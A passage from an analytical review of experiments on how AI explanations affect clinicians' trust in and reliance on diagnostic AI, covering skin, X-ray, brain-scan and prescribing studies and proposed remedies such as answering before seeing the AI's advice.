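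These figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that the estimated fall in accuracy was about thirty times more precise for high-confidence images than for images on which the AI was unsure, although the two estimates for trust were almost equally precise. The mismatch disappears if the two p-values were swapped, but then the significant fall in accuracy belongs to the images on which the AI was unsure. It also disappears if the two falls in accuracy were swapped, in which case accuracy on high-confidence images fell by 8.7 points. The table alone doesn't show which version is correct, so it is weak support for the claim that confident AI made clinicians over-rely on it.

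A June 2026 preprint, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, compares trust with correctness. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases, mostly from exams and textbooks. For each case, they ranked three AI answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. One answer came from OpenAI's o3 model with guideline search and other tools, one from o3 without tools, and one from an older model.

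These rankings, which the preprint calls "behavioral reliance", are closer to per-case trust ratings. The physicians never recorded their own diagnoses, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the rankings.

The physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right and in 49 of the 205 it got wrong. If their rankings are pooled, and a first-place ranking counts as high trust and any other ranking as low trust, the AUC is 0.86. For o3 without tools, the figures in the preprint give an AUC of only about 0.60. The physicians did not rank that version first in 37 of the 70 cases it got right.

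The preprint counts those 37 cases as aversion to AI. But physicians could rank only one answer first, so whenever both versions were right, at least one of them had to count as a case of aversion. A physician who thought all three answers were poor also had to rank one first, and would then count as over-relying on it.

The standard for correctness was also generous. Each model could give up to five answers, and another AI model marked the response correct if any of them was right.

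The physicians were much less discriminating about the reasoning. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 of the 315 cases. Since the model was right in only 110, at least 155 of those 265 explanations came with a wrong answer. The alternative reasoning may have been worse, but a hospital that saw only the 84% preference could easily overestimate the model's accuracy, which was 35%.

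### Does reliance improve when a condition raises trust?

To test whether higher stated trust goes with better reliance, a study needs a condition that raises trust. Explanations did not raise trust in the ultrasound study. With explanations, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly (p = 0.45), and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 (p = 0.084). The share of estimates that showed appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% (p = 0.3). If these changes were not due to chance, the explanations improved reliance while lowering trust.

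But neither change is distinguishable from chance. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change in appropriate reliance runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about ten. The researchers used a test for independent groups, although the same ten clinicians took part in both stages. If clinicians' scores in the two stages were correlated at 0.5, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.19, which is still inconclusive.

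Clinicians also varied widely around the averages. When explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved "trust and understanding". Another clinician's error fell by the same amount, but their agreement stayed between 29% and 37%, and they commented that the algorithm was sometimes "completely off". The explanations may have helped the first clinician accept the model's estimates and the second make better estimates independently.

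By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice. Their average agreement fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 (p = 0.046), even though the model had made their estimates much more accurate.

Trust rose in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision*. In that experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery, then revised them after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation, and acceptance correlated with trust.

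Trust and weight of advice did not always rise together. Among clinicians in surgical departments, average trust rose from 25.1 with results alone to 30.9 with the clinical explanation, on a scale from 8 to 40 (p < 0.001), but the increase in average weight of advice, from 0.48 to 0.58, was not significant (p = 0.67). In emergency medicine, trust rose by a similar amount, from 24.5 to 31.4, and weight of advice almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. The groups are small, so this contrast is only suggestive.

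The correlation between acceptance and trust could also come from more than one of the three comparisons. If it pools answers from all three versions of the tool, it might arise because clinicians who report more trust accept more advice in general, or because clinical explanations raise trust and acceptance for separate reasons.

More importantly, the abstract does not mention whether any of the advice was wrong, so the rise in acceptance doesn't show that clinicians relied on the advice more appropriately. Even if all the advice was right, the same explanations might also have persuaded clinicians to accept wrong advice.

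In the breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell but trust barely changed when the tool showed more than its classification. With the classification alone, clinicians were right on about 74% of images. When the tool also marked the location of the suspected tumour, trust rose by a non-significant 0.06 points, but accuracy fell by seven percentage points (p = 0.005). When it marked areas of high and low confidence as well, trust was 0.15 points lower (p = 0.073) and accuracy about seven percentage points lower (p = 0.009) than with the classification alone. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four versions was the best.

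The richer explanations may not have caused the fall in accuracy, because they always came last and with different images. If the last 20 images were harder, or the AI was wrong on more of them, accuracy would have fallen even without explanations. Whatever the cause, trust ratings stayed almost level while accuracy fell enough that a hospital should have been worried, so the ratings would have been a poor warning sign.

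*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) also found that explanations did not significantly change healthcare professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Between 57% and 74% had already responded positively to the AI's output alone, which left less room for improvement. Judging from the correlations in the paper, only about 23 people took part, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Lee, Freitas and their co-authors reported that professionals generally saw explanations as a way to support safety and trust, but that explanations had negative effects linked to confirmation bias for a substantial group. People with this bias give more weight to information that supports what they already believe, so a doctor could be most satisfied with an explanation when it helps her justify a mistake.

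### Weighing the evidence for a link

The findings for and against a link conflict less than they seem to. Küper and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 and −0.21 between trust and the two halves of appropriate reliance. A study of 86 doctors would have about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, and a study of ten about a 10% chance. A smaller study that finds no significant link is therefore weak evidence against a correlation of that size.

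The strongest correlations come from studies that compared one opinion with another. The correlation was 0.85 in the breast cancer experiment, and 0.61 between physicians' views of o3's reasoning and their rankings of its answers. The link was much weaker when the outcome was behaviour, as it was in the work on validating trust questionnaires. The behaviour here was the dermatologists' changes in diagnosis. These studies also differ in other ways, including whether they compared cases or clinicians.

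The best evidence therefore links trust to how much advice clinicians follow. The more trusting dermatologists also followed more of the wrong advice. This does not support the claim that trust makes clinicians better at choosing which advice to follow.

Even an experiment in which explanations raised trust and improved reliance would not prove that one caused the other. Suppose a heatmap draws a radiologist's attention to a small fracture she had missed. She corrects her diagnosis because she can now see the fracture, and she rates her trust in the AI higher because it helped her. Her decision would have improved even if her trust had stayed the same.

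To test the effect of trust itself, researchers could change clinicians' opinion of the tool without telling them anything about the patient. For example, they could give all the clinicians the same predictions and explanations, but tell only half of them that the tool had passed a large external validation. If trust helps clinicians distinguish right advice from wrong advice, the group told about the validation should follow more right advice without following more wrong advice. If trust only makes them more willing to follow the AI, they will follow more of both.

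## What explanations do when the AI is wrong

An experiment can reveal over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. The 2023 X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues included no wrong advice. Other researchers do include some, but usually not much, because they want the AI to resemble a good product. In the melanoma study, for example, each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions.

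### Primary care physicians and skin disease

The skin study that DHInsights described, in which primary care physicians improved most with the AI's prediction alone, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. The figures below come from an earlier preprint about the same experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

The 153 physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in their top three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: the AI's prediction with a confidence score, or the same prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a text explanation by an LLM. All the predictions, including the wrong ones, were the model's own, and the researchers chose the photographs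 so that each physician would see about 9.5 correct predictions and 2.5 wrong ones.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays, so almost all of the gain came from photographs where the AI was right. The gain on those photographs works out to about 27 points.

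A parallel experiment with 623 laypeople had a very different result. They judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's advice.

| | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
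| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

The LLM's text made laypeople follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. The text had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, adding the text to the prediction would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

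HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted incorrect guidance better than laypeople and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Both statements match the averages, but the evidence that physicians resisted wrong advice is weaker than it seems.

The main problem is that the physicians were so rarely right without AI that wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, even if they had followed all of it. Together they saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right without AI, or 11 for each display. The laypeople started at about 70% accuracy, so theirs could have fallen much further.

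Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. If a patient has Lyme disease and a physician changes her diagnosis from eczema to the AI's suggestion, pityriasis rosea, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. With only two possible answers, as in the laypeople's task, every switch changes the score. To find out how often physicians adopted the AI's errors, researchers would have to compare the physicians' answers with the AI's as well as with the correct diagnosis.

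The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, but with its help their first diagnosis was right on only about 33%. Their chance of including the right diagnosis in their top three rose much more, from 16% to about 60%, so they often seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. Rarely putting the AI's answer first protects physicians from its errors, but it doesn't show that they can recognize those errors.

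Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also measured the share of "deferential" participants, those who got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. But this measure partly reflects ability. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would still count as deferential about three times in four. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, because people who know less would fall into that group more often even if nobody followed the advice.

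The physicians improved by about eight points less with the LLM's text explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points less to 4 points more. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The claim about beginners has better support than the claim about experts. The text mainly helped physicians by making their confidence in their diagnoses match their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

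The reported confidence is participants' confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in the AI. The researchers gave participants Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, but the preprint's main results do not compare trust scores between explanations. The preprint's claim that laypeople "trusted LLM explanations more" is based on their accuracy when the AI was right, which reflects reliance.

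### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Clinicians can also discover an AI's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether 223 physicians would do so. The AI gave no explanations, so the two experiments are about learning from feedback.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

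The physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the others, which meant that many patients missed out on a drug that would have helped them. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for the rest.

The physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though they had just seen 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted it. Their trust was therefore poorly calibrated. Their ratings also did not predict their reliance on the AI, measured by how closely their treatment decisions followed its labels (p = 0.84).

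The error was hard to spot because acting on the labels made them look correct. With those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were useless, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients she had treated, or only those she hadn't.

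The second experiment removed this complication. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, whatever their label. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following a classification system can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. That might justify the first few treatment decisions, but it justifies the final ratings less well, because by then the physicians had seen enough patients to judge the drug for themselves.

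### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that rejecting correct AI advice harmed clinicians' performance more than following incorrect advice. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees checked the same 50 head scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions, held in random order. They had no AI in one session, the AI's prediction in another, and the prediction plus annotations on the scan in another.

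*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the same numbers of participants, scans and conditions, which is almost certainly the published version. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases. If every clinician saw that mix, each would have received about ten wrong suggestions, more than three times as many as in the melanoma study.

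Annotations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who gets 80% of scans right alone would then get 88% right. This figure combines the effect of the prediction with that of the annotations. Yesil's figures for confidence and reading time also compare correct advice with annotations to no AI. None of these figures shows whether annotations made clinicians follow more of the wrong advice.

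The finding that under-reliance did more harm also depends on how often the AI was wrong. In a yes-or-no task, clinicians make a wrong diagnosis either by rejecting right advice or by accepting wrong advice. If the AI gives 40 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones, a clinician who rejects one in eight of the right suggestions makes five errors. She would have to accept half of the wrong suggestions to make as many errors through over-reliance. Under-reliance can therefore account for most of the errors even among clinicians who are bad at spotting the AI's mistakes.

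The finding still matters because a hospital would hope to buy a tool that is right more than 80% of the time, and a more accurate tool gives clinicians even more good advice to reject. *Calibrating Reliance* also found this pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. Failing to use good advice was more common than following bad advice and had worse consequences.

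In the brain-scan study, clinicians rated advice with annotations 0.12 points more useful than the prediction alone (p = 0.0029). The difference was most noticeable among the less experienced participants. The study's main measures did not include trust.

### Earlier experiments

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* cites a 2021 paper by Jacobs and colleagues as part of the evidence that people do not correct enough of an AI's mistakes. Naiseh and colleagues examined the role of explanations in this problem in two studies, which Rosenbacke and colleagues included in their review.

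In the later study, from 2023, 41 physicians and pharmacists decided whether to approve chemotherapy prescriptions. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, they used a mock-up of familiar prescribing software that showed the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation to accept or reject the prescription. Some recommendations were wrong. Each came either alone or with one of four explanations: the reasons for that recommendation, the model's general logic, similar cases, or a change that would have reversed the recommendation.

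Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Naiseh and colleagues also measured trust, using five-point ratings and interviews. Participants found similar cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other explanations, but did not rate the AI as more technically competent when shown these two types.

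A larger experiment in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. The researchers chose at random which X-rays came with wrong advice. About half the explanations were boxes around the important part of the X-ray, and the rest were typical X-rays of the suggested disease for comparison.

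| | Boxes | Comparison X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The low accuracy in the second row is alarming, but some of those doctors would have been wrong without advice. The experiment can't show how many, because it had no condition without AI. It also had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none.

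The researchers also reported that boxes increased "simple trust", both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They defined simple trust as how quickly a doctor's final diagnosis came to agree with the advice, and did not ask doctors whether they trusted the AI. The score is the percentage of agreement divided by the time in seconds, so a doctor who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who takes 20 seconds scores 5.

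This score is meant to measure how much doctors rely on advice without checking it, but speed is an ambiguous sign of that because looking at a box on the same X-ray takes less time than comparing two X-rays. Doctors spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with comparison X-rays. Boxes would get a higher score even if doctors checked both kinds of advice equally carefully and agreed with them equally often. The result is a reason to worry about over-reliance, but it is not evidence that boxes raised the trust doctors reported.

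However, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the doctors found the advice. Radiologists rated right advice as more useful than wrong advice by about 1.2 points on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with about 0.4 points among the other doctors. Radiologists' ratings thus better reflected whether the advice was right, although they were ratings of usefulness, not trust.

### Persuasion, checking or skipping

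Researchers have three main accounts of what explanations do: they may persuade clinicians to accept the AI's advice, help clinicians check it, or have little effect because clinicians skip them. Each predicts a different change from the condition in which clinicians see only the AI's prediction.

| If explanations mainly… | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| persuade | More often | More often |
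| help clinicians check | More often | Less often |
| go unread | No change | No change |

The laypeople's results in the skin study fit the idea that explanations persuade people, as do the clinicians' results in the prescribing study by Naiseh and colleagues. The melanoma study's results were in the same direction, but the rise in agreement with wrong advice was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues suggest why text might be especially persuasive. A heatmap leaves the user to work out what the coloured area means, whereas a text explanation connects what the user can see to a diagnosis. In one of their examples, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the LLM that had to explain the prediction pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. The LLM rarely invented features, but more often treated ambiguous ones as signs of the predicted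 disease, so a user who checked the text against the photograph could easily have found it convincing.

An explanation exposes an error only if the clinician can see what is wrong with the explanation. A box around a patch of healthy lung might reveal the mistake, while a box around a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour might make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) write that explanations in natural language can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis, but a physician who verifies that a mole is asymmetrical has not verified that it is a melanoma.

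Some evidence suggests that clinicians use explanations to check advice. In the interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians often returned to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the reasons for a system's recommendation. In the brain-scan study, annotations reduced the rejection of correct advice, which supports half of the prediction. Support for the other half would require annotations to reduce the acceptance of wrong advice as well.

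To account for their physicians' results, Xu and colleagues argue that physicians use an explanation to check an existing hypothesis against medical knowledge, while laypeople use one to form a belief. That may be true, but their data on wrong advice do not show it. Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, even if they saw only its prediction, so if they were resisting the errors, they did not need an explanation to do so.

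The evidence that clinicians skip explanations comes mainly from a 2021 study by Naiseh and colleagues, the earlier of their two. They asked 16 physicians and pharmacists to use several kinds of explanation for cancer prescriptions. Some decided without properly engaging with the explanations because they were uninterested, did not want the delay, or found them redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked only for support for what they already thought.

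An experiment that finds no effect of explanations would fit this account but would not prove it. An explanation might persuade some clinicians and help others catch an error, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. Reading time doesn't settle the question either. With correct annotated advice, clinicians in the brain-scan study read scans about 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.071). Yesil attributes the lack of a clear time saving to the work of verifying the annotations, but the clinicians could equally have spent that time reading them and then accepting the advice.

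The evidence from clinicians currently best supports the persuasion account, because the prescribing study separated acceptance of advice from the ability to spot errors. But that study had only 41 participants. The accounts are also compatible, since the same doctor might check an explanation for a difficult scan and skip it for a routine one.

### Remedies tested on clinicians

The remedy researchers recommend most often is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Many physicians in *Nothing works without the doctor* already preferred to work this way, using the advice to question their finished assessment.

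Xu and colleagues tested this by randomizing when physicians saw the AI's advice. Half the physicians diagnosed each photograph alone and then saw the advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in the final round. Physicians who saw the advice last were an estimated two percentage points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from five points less accurate to nine points more.

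The preprint nevertheless calls the results "clear evidence" for having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer, because seeing the AI first was associated with more deference. Among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Each group had about 19 physicians, so the difference is three or four people. The measure also counts as deferential many physicians who just don't know the answer.

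If clinicians anchor on their first answer, having them commit to one before seeing the AI's would make them reject more good advice as well as bad. All the professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* answered first, yet appropriate reliance was well below 50% and under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also answered first, and they rarely switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. Neither result comes from a comparison with clinicians who saw the advice first, so neither shows that the order caused the under-reliance.

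Another option is to leave out the explanation, but the skin study's evidence for this is too uncertain to justify a general rule. In the brain-scan study, clinicians were less likely to reject correct advice when they saw annotations, so removing the annotations could increase under-reliance.

Other ideas remain proposals. Naiseh and colleagues worked with eight clinicians on designs that would interrupt habitual acceptance, for example by showing an alternative recommendation or asking for confirmation before a decision takes effect. Xu and colleagues suggest giving a short explanation for routine cases and more evidence when the clinician and the AI disagree. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians reading X-rays, proposes a training phase with selected cases that show where a system does well and where it fails, but leaves its design open.

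The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw the outcome for each of their 60 patients but did not realize that the AI's labels were useless. A training phase should therefore probably tell clinicians which suggestions were wrong and what those cases had in common.
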